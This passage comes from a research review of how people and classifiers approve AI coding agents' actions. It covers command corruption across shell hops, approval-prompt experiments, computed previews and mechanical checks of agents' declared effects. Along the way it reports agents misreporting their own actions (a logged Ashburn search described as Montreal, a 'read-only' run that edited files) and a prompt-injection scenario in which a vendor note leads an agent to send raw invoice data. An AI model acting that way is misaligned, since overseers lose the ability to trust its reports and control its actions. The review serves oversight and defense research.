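1. Tool serialization: the harness converts the fields of the tool call into a form it can pass on.
2. Host wrapper: the harness surrounds the command with text of its own and starts a shell.
3. Shell parse: the shell interprets the quotation marks, variables and other special characters.
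4. Process interface: the shell and the operating system hand the arguments to the program.
5. Target parser: the program interprets its arguments.

Let *a* be the intended action and *r*ᵢ the action that the receiver at hop *i* understands. The property holds if *r*ᵢ = *a* at every hop. Otherwise, the first divergence is the first hop at which they differ. An early change can hide later ones. On one path with two faulty hops, 38 of the path's 69 failures appeared only after the researchers repaired the first hop.

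The study's example of a changed command involves JavaScript. Suppose an agent on Windows proposes this command in PowerShell 5.1, one of the Windows shells:

`node -e 'console.log("test")'`

The command is meant to make Node, which runs JavaScript, print the word "test". PowerShell handles the single quotes correctly and gets the argument `console.log("test")`. Windows gives a program its arguments as one line of text, and PowerShell 5.1 puts this argument into the line without protecting the double quotes. Node's startup code treats them as marks around an argument and removes them. Node therefore receives `console.log(test)`, which would print the value of a variable named `test`. No such variable exists, so Node stops with an error. The first divergence is at the fourth hop, and a reviewer checking the command carefully would have found nothing wrong with it.

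Other changes cause no error. Suppose an agent writes a folder's path to a file:

`printf 'C:\\temp' > folder.txt`

The `printf` command turns a double backslash into a single one, so the file should contain `C:\temp`. If an earlier step has already merged the two backslashes, `printf` reads `\t` as a tab. It writes `C:`, a tab and `emp`, and reports success.

To find out how often calls change, the researchers collected 47,828 shell calls that six developers at one company had produced in 261 working sessions over 11 weeks, using Claude Code and Codex on Windows. Rerunning the commands would have been dangerous, so they substituted a small program that reported what it received and executed nothing. They then used the receiver's own parser to decide whether a difference mattered. Comparing characters would have given false alarms, because a shell can interpret two different texts the same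 way.

The closest analysis of Claude Code's Bash tool covered 7,491 calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. The tool changed 902 of these, or 12.0 percent. It changed no other Bash calls in the collection, so the rate for all 32,259 was about 2.8 percent. But it changed 67 percent of the calls that contained a double backslash, and every call of at least 8,000 characters.

Very long commands were cut off, and all 11 of the cut-off calls that ran before the researchers installed a repair failed with an error. Merged backslashes were harder to notice. Before the repair, 535 of the 663 calls with changed backslashes (80.7 percent) carried out the wrong action without any reported error.

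When an altered command fails, the error message can point to the wrong cause. The sessions contained 426 Bash or Python parsing errors, and the researchers traced 306 of them to commands that had been valid when the model wrote them. In each case the agent was told that its own text was wrong, so it might propose an unnecessary correction and ask the user to approve that too.

These rates may not apply to other users. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, only 5 of 605 and 2 of 52 calls of the vulnerable kinds had changed, and none of those changes produced an error. On Linux, every call arrived as written when the harness passed the command to the shell as a single argument, including 161,214 calls from the outside developers. Some calls did change when the harness typed the command into an interactive shell or rewrote it first.

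Linux users can still run into the problem when a command passes through a second shell, as often happens when an agent works on a remote machine. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write Bash commands for 56 small tasks, most of them with awkward quotation marks or special characters. They ran each command directly, then again through one additional shell that reinterpreted the text. The extra shell lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations. This was a deliberate stress test, but a real remote connection lowered success rates by almost exactly the same amount.

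The shell can also return a success code when a run has failed. In QuoteBench, between 23.4 and 47.0 percent of the failed runs ended with a success code but left files or other data in the wrong state. A harness that relied on the code to decide whether a trial run had worked would miss these failures.

Li and colleagues also told the models about the additional shell and had them write new commands. The original commands from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had solved 94.6 percent of the tasks when run directly and 30.4 percent when run through the additional shell. Its new commands solved 55.4 percent when run directly and 91.1 percent through that shell. To judge whether one of these commands is right, a reviewer would need to know how many shells will interpret it, which the command alone may not show.

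## Do reviewers notice a dangerous action when they are shown it?

The commands in the Cursor accidents looked harmless, so even a careful reviewer would probably have approved them. Other commands are visibly dangerous to a reviewer who knows the command language, and that reviewer can stop them by reading them. In 2026 Anthropic put such commands into ordinary approval prompts, and most people approved them.

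### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study in a test environment, away from their own projects. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

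Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Auto mode, the classifier that can review actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
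| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5 percent of those it missed. A human reviewer behind the classifier would have been a weak second check because people tended to miss the same commands.

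Refusals also fell during sessions, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Research on browser warnings has found a similar decline in attention with repeated exposure, called habituation, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. But habituation may not explain the whole drop. Testers who approve everything quickly probably get through more prompts, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start.

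There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6 percent is the rate in real work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the refusals reflected any recognition of danger. And Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default on several plans, so it had an interest in the result of the comparison.

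Anthropic also offers some evidence from real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

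The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior, but points out that auto mode missed 11 percent of the commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through malicious instructions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), who have no product to defend, found a similarly low rate of noticing in a different setting. In their study, *Are You Sure?*, 303 people worked with agents that attackers had compromised, and only 8.6 percent perceived the deception.

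The experiment's main lesson for previews is that reviewers may not take in an action even when it is displayed to them. The whole command was on the screen, but the testers weren't shown a preview of its effects, such as a list of the files they were about to lose. The experiment therefore can't show whether a computed preview would have worked better.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They aren't necessarily careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. More worryingly, testers late in a session of the experiment refused only about 5 percent of clearly dangerous commands, close to the 3 percent of all prompts that users reject. The two groups differ, but tired reviewers seem to barely distinguish dangerous commands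 from ordinary ones.

By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully because plans are less frequent and use ordinary language. But users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, observes that file edits come with diffs and plan approvals with abstract plans, while most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Reviewers thus get the least information about the kind of action whose effects are hardest to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' file handling, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, although approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The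 study attributes 31 of 290 reports partly to prompts that show commands rather than their effects on files.

Many commands never reach a reviewer. Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review approval prompts carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and reading secrets. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the others, a difference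 that could easily be due to chance.

These shares are self-reported, and the true ones may be higher. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) includes a study of everyday AI use, with only 12 participants, which found that people often don't notice when their own oversight lapses.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It is also possible that cautious people both inspect diffs and read prompts, and that neither habit causes the other.

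### Plans that look right

A plan is easier to read than a command, but a reader can still miss its flaws. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written a plan for each task, three of them correct and three flawed, and a simulated agent carried out each plan. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could intervene while the agent carried it out. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome.

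Among the groups that couldn't edit the plans, trust was almost the same for correct and flawed plans. Between 81 and 97 percent trusted each correct plan, and between 79 and 97 percent trusted each flawed one.

The clearest failure came in a task with two currency exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always skipped an exchange. Depending on the group, 80 to 89 percent of participants trusted this plan, although it never produced the right result. To spot the flaw, participants had to apply a rule of the experiment's planning format that they had learned only in a short tutorial, so people might more easily notice an error such as a wrong account name.

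The agent often succeeded with the other two plans, even though they were labelled flawed. With the unedited credit card plan, it completed the task correctly in 72 to 78 percent of cases, so trusting that plan was fairly reasonable. With the plan for booking a television repair, it succeeded in only 42 to 44 percent of cases, yet at least 90 percent of reviewers trusted the plan.

Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. Editing improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point quality scale, but it made all three correct plans worse on average. He et al. attribute the misplaced trust to the plans' clear, logical structure, which made them plausible at first glance. The experiment had no version with badly written plans, so it doesn't test that explanation directly.

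The gap between this experiment and the 39 percent rejection rate in Claude Code is probably due more to the users than to the plans. A developer usually knows the project and has an opinion about how to change it, whereas these participants were working on tasks someone else had invented.

### Explanations and unwarranted reliance

Researchers have long studied whether people make better use of AI advice when the AI also explains it. Better use means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, but many experiments have found that explanations make people follow both kinds more often.

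In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI's help. The AI formed one assessment from the photos and another from the specifications, and combined them into its advice. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the separate assessments, a written explanation, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

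Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants followed the advice more often when they could see the agreement. Seeing that the assessments conflicted didn't change their decisions. Explanations also made participants follow the advice more. This improved their accuracy somewhat because the advice was usually right, but it didn't help them pick out the errors.

A reviewer of the DELETE command could make the same mistake on seeing the number 40 in both the description and the predicted output.

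Other experiments had similar results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people who received wrong suggestions made more errors than people who received none, whether the suggestion was a label alone, written reasoning or highlighted text. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

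Agents' accounts of their own work can have this effect too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified their decision by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. For the last study, the researchers designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

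One participant in the first study watched an agent order a pizza, with the model's log shown next to the browser. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two of them. People may believe a false statement even when the correct fact is shown beside it, if the statement is easier to read. Attention is also limited. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as a result.

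Explanations can help when they make an error easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people solved mazes with an AI that sometimes gave a wrong answer. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. In hard mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. They could check whether it crossed a wall, which took much less effort than solving the maze themselves.

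Links to evidence seem to help for a similar reason. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources discouraged people from accepting incorrect ones. An agent's sentence about 40 test accounts is like an explanation without a source. A list of the matching email addresses is more like the path through the maze, because a reader can check it for customers.

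### What wallet users sign

Cryptocurrency wallets ask users to approve actions by signing requests, which are hard to read. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, tested whether translating these requests helps. They split 128 people with wallet experience into two equal groups. One group saw requests as the popular wallet MetaMask displays them. The other also saw a plain-language summary with the important fields highlighted and a green, yellow or red risk label. A program produced the summary mainly from rules and templates, so it counts as a computed preview written in sentences.

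Participants decided whether to sign each of six requests. Two were dangerous: a phishing request and an unlimited approval, which lets someone else spend all of the user's tokens of one kind.

| Request | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited approval | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | 32.7% | 17.7% |
| Login to a marketplace (low risk) | 61.5% | 86.3% |
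| Creating a digital collectible (low risk) | 57.7% | 92.2% |

The summary made people more willing to sign the safe requests and less willing to sign the dangerous ones, so it didn't simply frighten them. People with the ordinary screen also felt sure of their decisions. More than a third of them signed the unlimited approval, yet the group's average confidence in that decision was 4.0 out of 5.

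The effect of the sentences is hard to separate from the effect of the colored risk labels. Participants mentioned the labels more often than anything else, and a red label amounts to advice not to sign. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The percentages fit groups of 52 and 51 people rather than 64 each, and the text and a table give different average decision times. These problems probably don't overturn the result for the unlimited approval, because the difference there is large.

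Qin and Duan's program decodes a request without running it, and simulated balances seem to have had no comparable test with users. Interviews for *TxSum* (2025) suggest that people would welcome them. The nine wallet users interviewed, most of them experienced, thought about transactions in terms of which tokens move where, and wanted that information together with a short summary. They also admitted to approving transactions they couldn't fully interpret. But people may want simulated balances without understanding them, and interviews can't show whether they would notice a loss hidden among several transfers.

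### Adding facts to the approval prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the choice between a description and a computed preview. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so a reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

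Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They saw one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the user's original instructions and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
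| The same facts as with the log, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

On the last screen, the statement for the auditor example begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." In this design, such statements come from recorded events, never from the agent's account of its own work.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether the statement helped further. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests on either screen.

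The extra facts take time to read. At these speeds, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 32 minutes with the log. A developer in the middle of a project might well stop reading before finishing all 50.

Even with the short description, people refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of the requests were unsafe, so participants soon had reason to look for problems. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real use. Dangerous requests were also too common in the wallet experiment, where they made up two of the six. Both experiments are therefore better evidence of which screens help attentive people than of how many mistakes people make at work.

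These studies also don't directly compare a computed preview with a model-written description. Hossain and colleagues' screens differ in both the amount and the source of their information, and the short description wasn't a false or incomplete account by the agent. No published experiment appears to show some people computed previews and others a model's descriptions of the same actions, then measure which group stops more of the dangerous ones.

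### Computed and predicted effects with a model as reviewer

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for predicted previews, but with a model as the reviewer. In each of its 102 tasks, a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer who judges only the request and command can't tell the two apart.

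The reviewing model was given the whole conversation and the command, and in two conditions also a report of the command's effects. For one report, the model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to. For the other, a program ran the command in an isolated copy of the system and recorded what changed.

| Information about effects | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
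|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted by the model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer prevented slightly more harm with predictions than with observed effects, though the difference is only four tasks and the researchers ran each task once. But it blocked 63 of the 102 harmless commands when it had predictions, compared with one when it had observed effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the reviewer uncertain, so it blocks commands to be safe. A person with the same uncertainty might approve them instead, since people seem to approve by default.

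The tasks also limit what can be concluded from auto mode's 89 percent, because 62.7 percent of the dangerous ones ended in harm when auto mode was the reviewer. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran it with a non-Anthropic model as the classifier, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. But the classifier doesn't see tool outputs, so it has little evidence of danger when a command looks harmless. Its advantage over people in Anthropic's experiment applies to commands whose text reveals the danger.

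### Misleading fluency or unread output

Reviewers may approve dangerous actions because a fluent description reassures them and they stop looking, or because they can't easily understand commands and other technical output and so don't read them. If the descriptions are the problem, developers should remove them from the approval screen or make them less prominent, but if the unexplained output is the problem, they should add more explanation.

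The plan and pizza examples support the first explanation, since people believed readable text that was wrong. The wallet experiment supports the second, because a translation greatly reduced the number of dangerous signatures. Anthropic's experiment could support either, because the company's article leaves open whether the altered prompts included a model-written description. If a harmless description stayed above the dangerous command, it may have misled the testers. If there was no description, they failed to read or understand the command itself.

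Both explanations are probably right, for different screens. The plain sentences that helped in experiments were accurate, because a program had derived them from the request or the researchers had made sure they were correct, while the fluent text that did damage was wrong. People seem to accept readable text without much checking, so clear wording makes a true preview more useful and a false one more dangerous. One participant in the wallet experiment worried that a wrong explanation would be worse than none. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong summaries.

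Neither explanation covers reviewers who have stopped paying attention to any prompts. The fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that repetition matters whatever the screen contains, and no experiment here tested whether people still pay attention to a computed preview after 50 prompts. People may also understand a preview but see no reason to act on it. In *Foresee* (2026), a study of AI-generated previews of possible outcomes, users could recognize a warning as hypothetical and still see little reason to inspect it, because they didn't connect it with anything they could check or change at that moment. A tired reviewer could treat "312 rows in accounts match" the same way, unless the screen also showed that there were only 40 test accounts.

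## Can a description be derived from computed facts, or tested against them?

For many actions, a program could generate readable text for the approval screen from the request itself, as in the wallet experiment. A harness can also have a second model summarize a computed preview, or test the agent's own description against a trial run or a log.

### Sentences filled from fields

Terraform produces its summary line from a template, a sentence with blanks that a program fills with computed values. In the sample output in HashiCorp's *Machine-readable UI Output Reference*, one message contains both the counts `"add":1`, `"change":0` and `"remove":0` and the sentence "Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy." Terraform builds the sentence from the counts, so the two always agree. Other programs can also read the sentence, because its wording never varies. HashiCorp notes in a source code comment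 that two of its own products accidentally came to depend on the exact format.

Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, propose templates for blockchain wallets. Under their standard, which is still a draft, the makers of a program on Ethereum publish a file with a short text for each of the program's functions and rules for displaying each value. This is how one of the draft's examples works for USDT, a digital token:

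```
Function:  transfer(address to, uint256 value)
Request:   value = 100000000, to = a 42-character address
Template:  Send {value} to {to}
Screen:    Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth
```

The wallet first checks that the file applies to the program the request is addressed to. It then identifies the function from a short code in the request and decodes the two values. USDT amounts have six decimal places, so 100000000 becomes 100, and the wallet looks up a readable name for the address in a directory. If the wallet can't fill one of the blanks, it has to drop the whole sentence and show the word "Send" with the values listed separately. A file can also set a threshold above which an amount appears as "Unlimited" instead of a number with dozens of digits, which would be useful for requests like the unlimited approval in the wallet experiment.

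A template can still mislead if its author made a mistake or meant to deceive. Castillo and colleagues also warn that a worthless token can carry the name USDT, so a wallet could fill in the template correctly and still produce a false sentence. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* explains that a file's presence in the public registry doesn't mean it is safe. Auditors can sign a statement that a file faithfully represents what the program does, and each wallet chooses which auditors to trust. This division of work is sensible because one check of a template covers every transaction that uses it, while a model's sentence needs checking each time.

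A template that takes its values only from the tool call can't show more than the call contains. For the test accounts, it might produce "Delete rows from accounts where email contains 'test'". That is correct and easier to read than SQL, but it doesn't show that 312 accounts would be deleted or that orders would be deleted too. If the harness fills the template from the trial run, the sentence can read "Deletes 312 rows from accounts and 1,905 rows from orders".

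Liquibase, a program for managing database changes, has a template of this kind for large deletions. With a limit of 50 rows, its message for the agent's command would begin "312 rows will be affected, which is more than the allowed '50' rows."

### Summaries by a second model

Templates work for actions with a few known fields. A 300-line diff has no field that contains the point of the change, so someone or something has to summarize it. A harness could give this job to a second model that receives the diff or plan but not the agent's conversation. In the test-accounts case, a model that read only the output of the trial run would have no reason to write 40, because it would not have seen the project's notes.

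The second model can still misread the diff. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (2025), Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam measured how often models do this when writing commit messages (short notes that developers store with a set of changes) and review comments (which point out a problem or suggest an improvement). They trained three small models to write both from diffs and checked 1,596 of the results by hand. They counted a text as a hallucination if it clearly departed from the diff or the task, or contradicted itself.

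| Model | Hallucinated commit messages | Hallucinated review comments |
|---|---|---|
| CCT5 | 19.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 21.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 14.2% | 42.8% |

The figures for commit messages are more relevant to previews, since a commit message describes a change without judging it. Avoiding hallucinations wasn't enough to make a message useful. Between 7 and 16 percent were too vague to be useful, and the researchers couldn't judge another 6 to 16 percent without knowing more about the project. Only 55 to 61 percent were clearly both sound and informative.

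The most common error was a statement that conflicted with the diff. In one case, the condition `< 3` limited the new code to protocol versions below 3, but the message described a fix for version 3. Someone who approved the change based on that message would have been wrong about which systems it affected.

These models are small and now old. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones on 97 pull requests at the software company Atlassian. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 wrote 143 review comments, and 32 of them (22 percent) contained at least one claim that the diff didn't support. The paper gives the example of a comment that warns of a database attack, although the diff contains no database commands. That is about half the rate Liu and colleagues found for review comments, but the two studies used different projects and definitions, so better models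 may not account for the whole difference.

A third model can check the second one's text against the diff. The best judge that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested was Gemini 3, prompted to look for evidence both for and against each comment. Its precision and recall were both 0.85. Asking the same model a plain question worked almost as well, with precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.81, and cost about a cent per comment. Averaging the scores from four prompts did worse than using the best prompt alone.

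The judge looked less useful when the researchers compared its verdicts with developers' ratings. Developers gave a thumbs-up to 66 percent of all 557 comments and to 67 to 72 percent of those the judge classified as sound, depending on the model and prompt. But ratings are a poor measure of accuracy, because developers may dislike an accurate comment for being trivial.

Neither study tested summaries in approval prompts, and today's best models may well make fewer errors. Liu and colleagues think review comments go wrong more often than commit messages because they require judgments beyond what the diff shows. If so, a harness would probably do better to ask the second model what a change does than whether it is safe.

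A program could also reject any summary containing a number that doesn't appear in the computed preview. This check would catch an invented 40, but it would have passed the message about version 3, because the diff contained a 3.

A summary also covers no more than the preview it summarizes. The query plan for the DELETE command omits the orders, so a faithful summary of the plan would omit them too. Readers may find the omission harder to notice in fluent prose than in a plan that looks technical and partial.

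### Expected effects, tested in a trial run

An agent's belief about its action becomes more useful if the agent states it in a form that a program can test. Along with the sentence "Removes the 40 test accounts", the agent could fill in a field with the number of rows it expects to delete from each table. The harness would then run the command in a transaction, count the deletions in every table and roll back:

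```
expected = { accounts: 40 }          # any table not listed: 0

BEGIN
run the DELETE command
observed = deletions in each table   # { accounts: 312, orders: 1905 }
ROLLBACK

for each table in expected or observed:
    if observed[table] ≠ expected[table]:
        stop and show both numbers
```

The command fails this check twice, because 312 is not 40 and 1,905 is not 0. Either mismatch alone would stop it. The harness can detect that the agent was wrong about something, and show the reviewer where, without a definition of a test account or a way to tell which number is right.

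MSSQLTips' *SQL Server stored procedure to safely delete data* gives a simpler version for a single table. The user supplies a condition and the number of rows it should match. The procedure commits the deletion if the count matches. Otherwise it rolls back and prints how many rows it would have deleted.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states a related requirement for actions of any kind:

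`Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)`

Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects that action *a* really has in state *S*. Req(*a*) is the set of effects that the action requests, as determined by a monitoring program outside the agent's control. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* requires every real effect to be among the requested ones, because a changed tool or harness may do more than the call suggests. The row-count check is stricter in one respect, because it also stops an action that does too little. If only 38 accounts matched, nothing unexpected would be lost, but the mismatch could still show that the agent had misunderstood the data.

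All of these checks depend on the expectation. MSSQLTips warns that its procedure doesn't examine the condition. If a user entered `WHERE 1=1`, which is true of every row, and the table's full row count, the procedure would empty the table.

An agent could make a similar mistake in good faith. Suppose it counts the addresses that match `'%test%'` before the deletion, gets 312, and concludes that the company has 312 test accounts. It then declares 312, and the trial run confirms the number. The 1,905 orders would still stop the command. But if the 272 real customers among those matches had never ordered anything, every comparison would pass and the company would lose them.

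The check works in the original example because the 40 came from the project's notes and the 312 from the database. An expected number adds almost nothing if the agent derives it from the same pattern as the command. A harness could reduce this problem by taking the number from the user's request, if the request gives one, or by showing the reviewer where the agent got it. If the agent declares a new number after a mismatch, the harness should keep the old one on the screen, since the new one may be copied from the trial's result.

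A matching count also doesn't show that the command deletes the right rows, since it could delete forty customers instead of forty test accounts. The agent could declare a property of the rows too, for example that every deleted address belongs to the company's own domain. The harness would check each row for this property in the trial run, and the customers with "contest" in their addresses would fail. If some developers had used private addresses for their test accounts, those would also fail, and the reviewer would have to decide what to do.

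The agent's choice of property matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks on whether an action achieved its intended effect. For the DELETE command, the obvious check is that no test accounts remain. That check would pass even after the command had deleted 272 customers, because it covers only what should disappear. The declaration also has to cover what should stay, as the zero for every unlisted table does. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model inferred an incomplete set of conditions, so a harness shouldn't rely on the agent to think of every condition.

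Checks in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* can return "unknown" as well as true or false, for instance when a system takes time to show a change. A preview also needs an "unknown" result. If the trial run can't observe some kind of effect, the harness should report that to the reviewer instead of counting it as a pass. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) likewise compares an action's real changes with an approved outcome only within a boundary where the system is known to observe changes properly.

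Exact counts can cause false alarms. If a developer added a test account last week, 41 rows would match and the harness would stop a correct command. A ceiling, such as Liquibase's row limit, is less strict. But Liquibase's documentation cautions that the check runs only statements that insert, update or delete rows. It skips any others in the file, so its count may be wrong and it can miss a large deletion. Its default severity is "INFO", with an exit code of 0, which programs normally use to report success, so an automated process that checked only the exit code would continue.

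The same method could work outside databases. In their experiment with predicted and observed effects, Wu and colleagues turned off the network for the trial runs and traced each command's requests to the operating system. The trace still recorded each attempted connection, including its destination and the files the process had read beforehand. An agent that declared "no network access" for a command that tried to connect would therefore fail the check, even though no data was sent.

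Some expectations can come from fixed rules instead of from the agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes running a proposed action in a sandbox and testing the outcome against fixed safety rules. In its example, an agent is about to publish a text, and the trial shows that the unredacted version would disclose protected information. The agent revises the draft, and the system tests the new version separately. A company could similarly forbid cleanup tasks from deleting any account with a paid order. That rule would stop the DELETE command even if the agent had declared 312 accounts and 1,905 orders in advance.

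### Statements compared with recorded calls

A harness can't always run an action in advance, but it can record what the agent does and compare the record with what the agent writes. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Oracle engineers Vispute and Kadam present such a system for agents that investigate technical faults. The agent writes down its intention, tool calls and conclusions at each step, while three separate programs log the requests to external tools, the shell commands and the changes to files. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them.

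After the session, another program looks for calls that appear in only one of the two records, and for differences in the tool names and inputs. It then scores the agent's account between 0 and 1. In one mismatch, the agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its request was for Ashburn. Someone reading only the agent's account would have believed that the agent had searched Montreal.

This comparison is mechanical, unlike the detector of unfaithful reports, which uses a model to interpret each claim. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it can't test the agent's stated reasons, and they had not yet published full results. It also comes too late to inform the approval of the action. But the harness has both the description and the call before anything runs, so it could compare the two regions then and flag the conflict. The agent would have to write the region in a separate field, because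 a program can't reliably find it in free text.

The record of a call doesn't include its effects. The description "Removes the 40 test accounts" can match the logged DELETE command even if the command deleted other accounts. *EPISTEME* (2026) therefore compares what the agent declares with what the call does. For each tool call, the agent declares a type, such as read-only, revert or cleanup. The harness runs the call, records which files changed, and checks whether those changes contradict the declared type. For example, a cleanup may delete only files that the agent created.

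In the main example in *EPISTEME*, an agent declared a read-only experiment and ran `sed`, a text-editing command, which changed a test file. *EPISTEME* argues that the text of a command isn't enough to determine whether it will change files. A command to delete a file changes nothing if the file doesn't exist, and a Python script can write files without any word that indicates this. The harness also reports any change to files that the operator has marked as protected, whatever type the agent declared.

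These types are coarser than row counts, but they are much easier to declare correctly. An agent may not know how many accounts match a pattern, but it should know whether it means to change anything. But a broad type permits a lot. An agent that truthfully declared a change to the database would pass the check whether it deleted 40 accounts or 312.

*EPISTEME* runs its check after the call, so it can catch a false declaration but not prevent the first change. A harness that ran the call on a copy could make the same comparison before asking for approval.

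### A reviewer that doesn't read the agent's prose

All of these checks test the agent's text. Anthropic instead removes that text from the input to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, while the harness strips out the agent's own messages, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and the output of its tools. In the test accounts example, the classifier would receive the user's request to remove the accounts and the DELETE command, but not the agent's description, "Removes the 40 test accounts".

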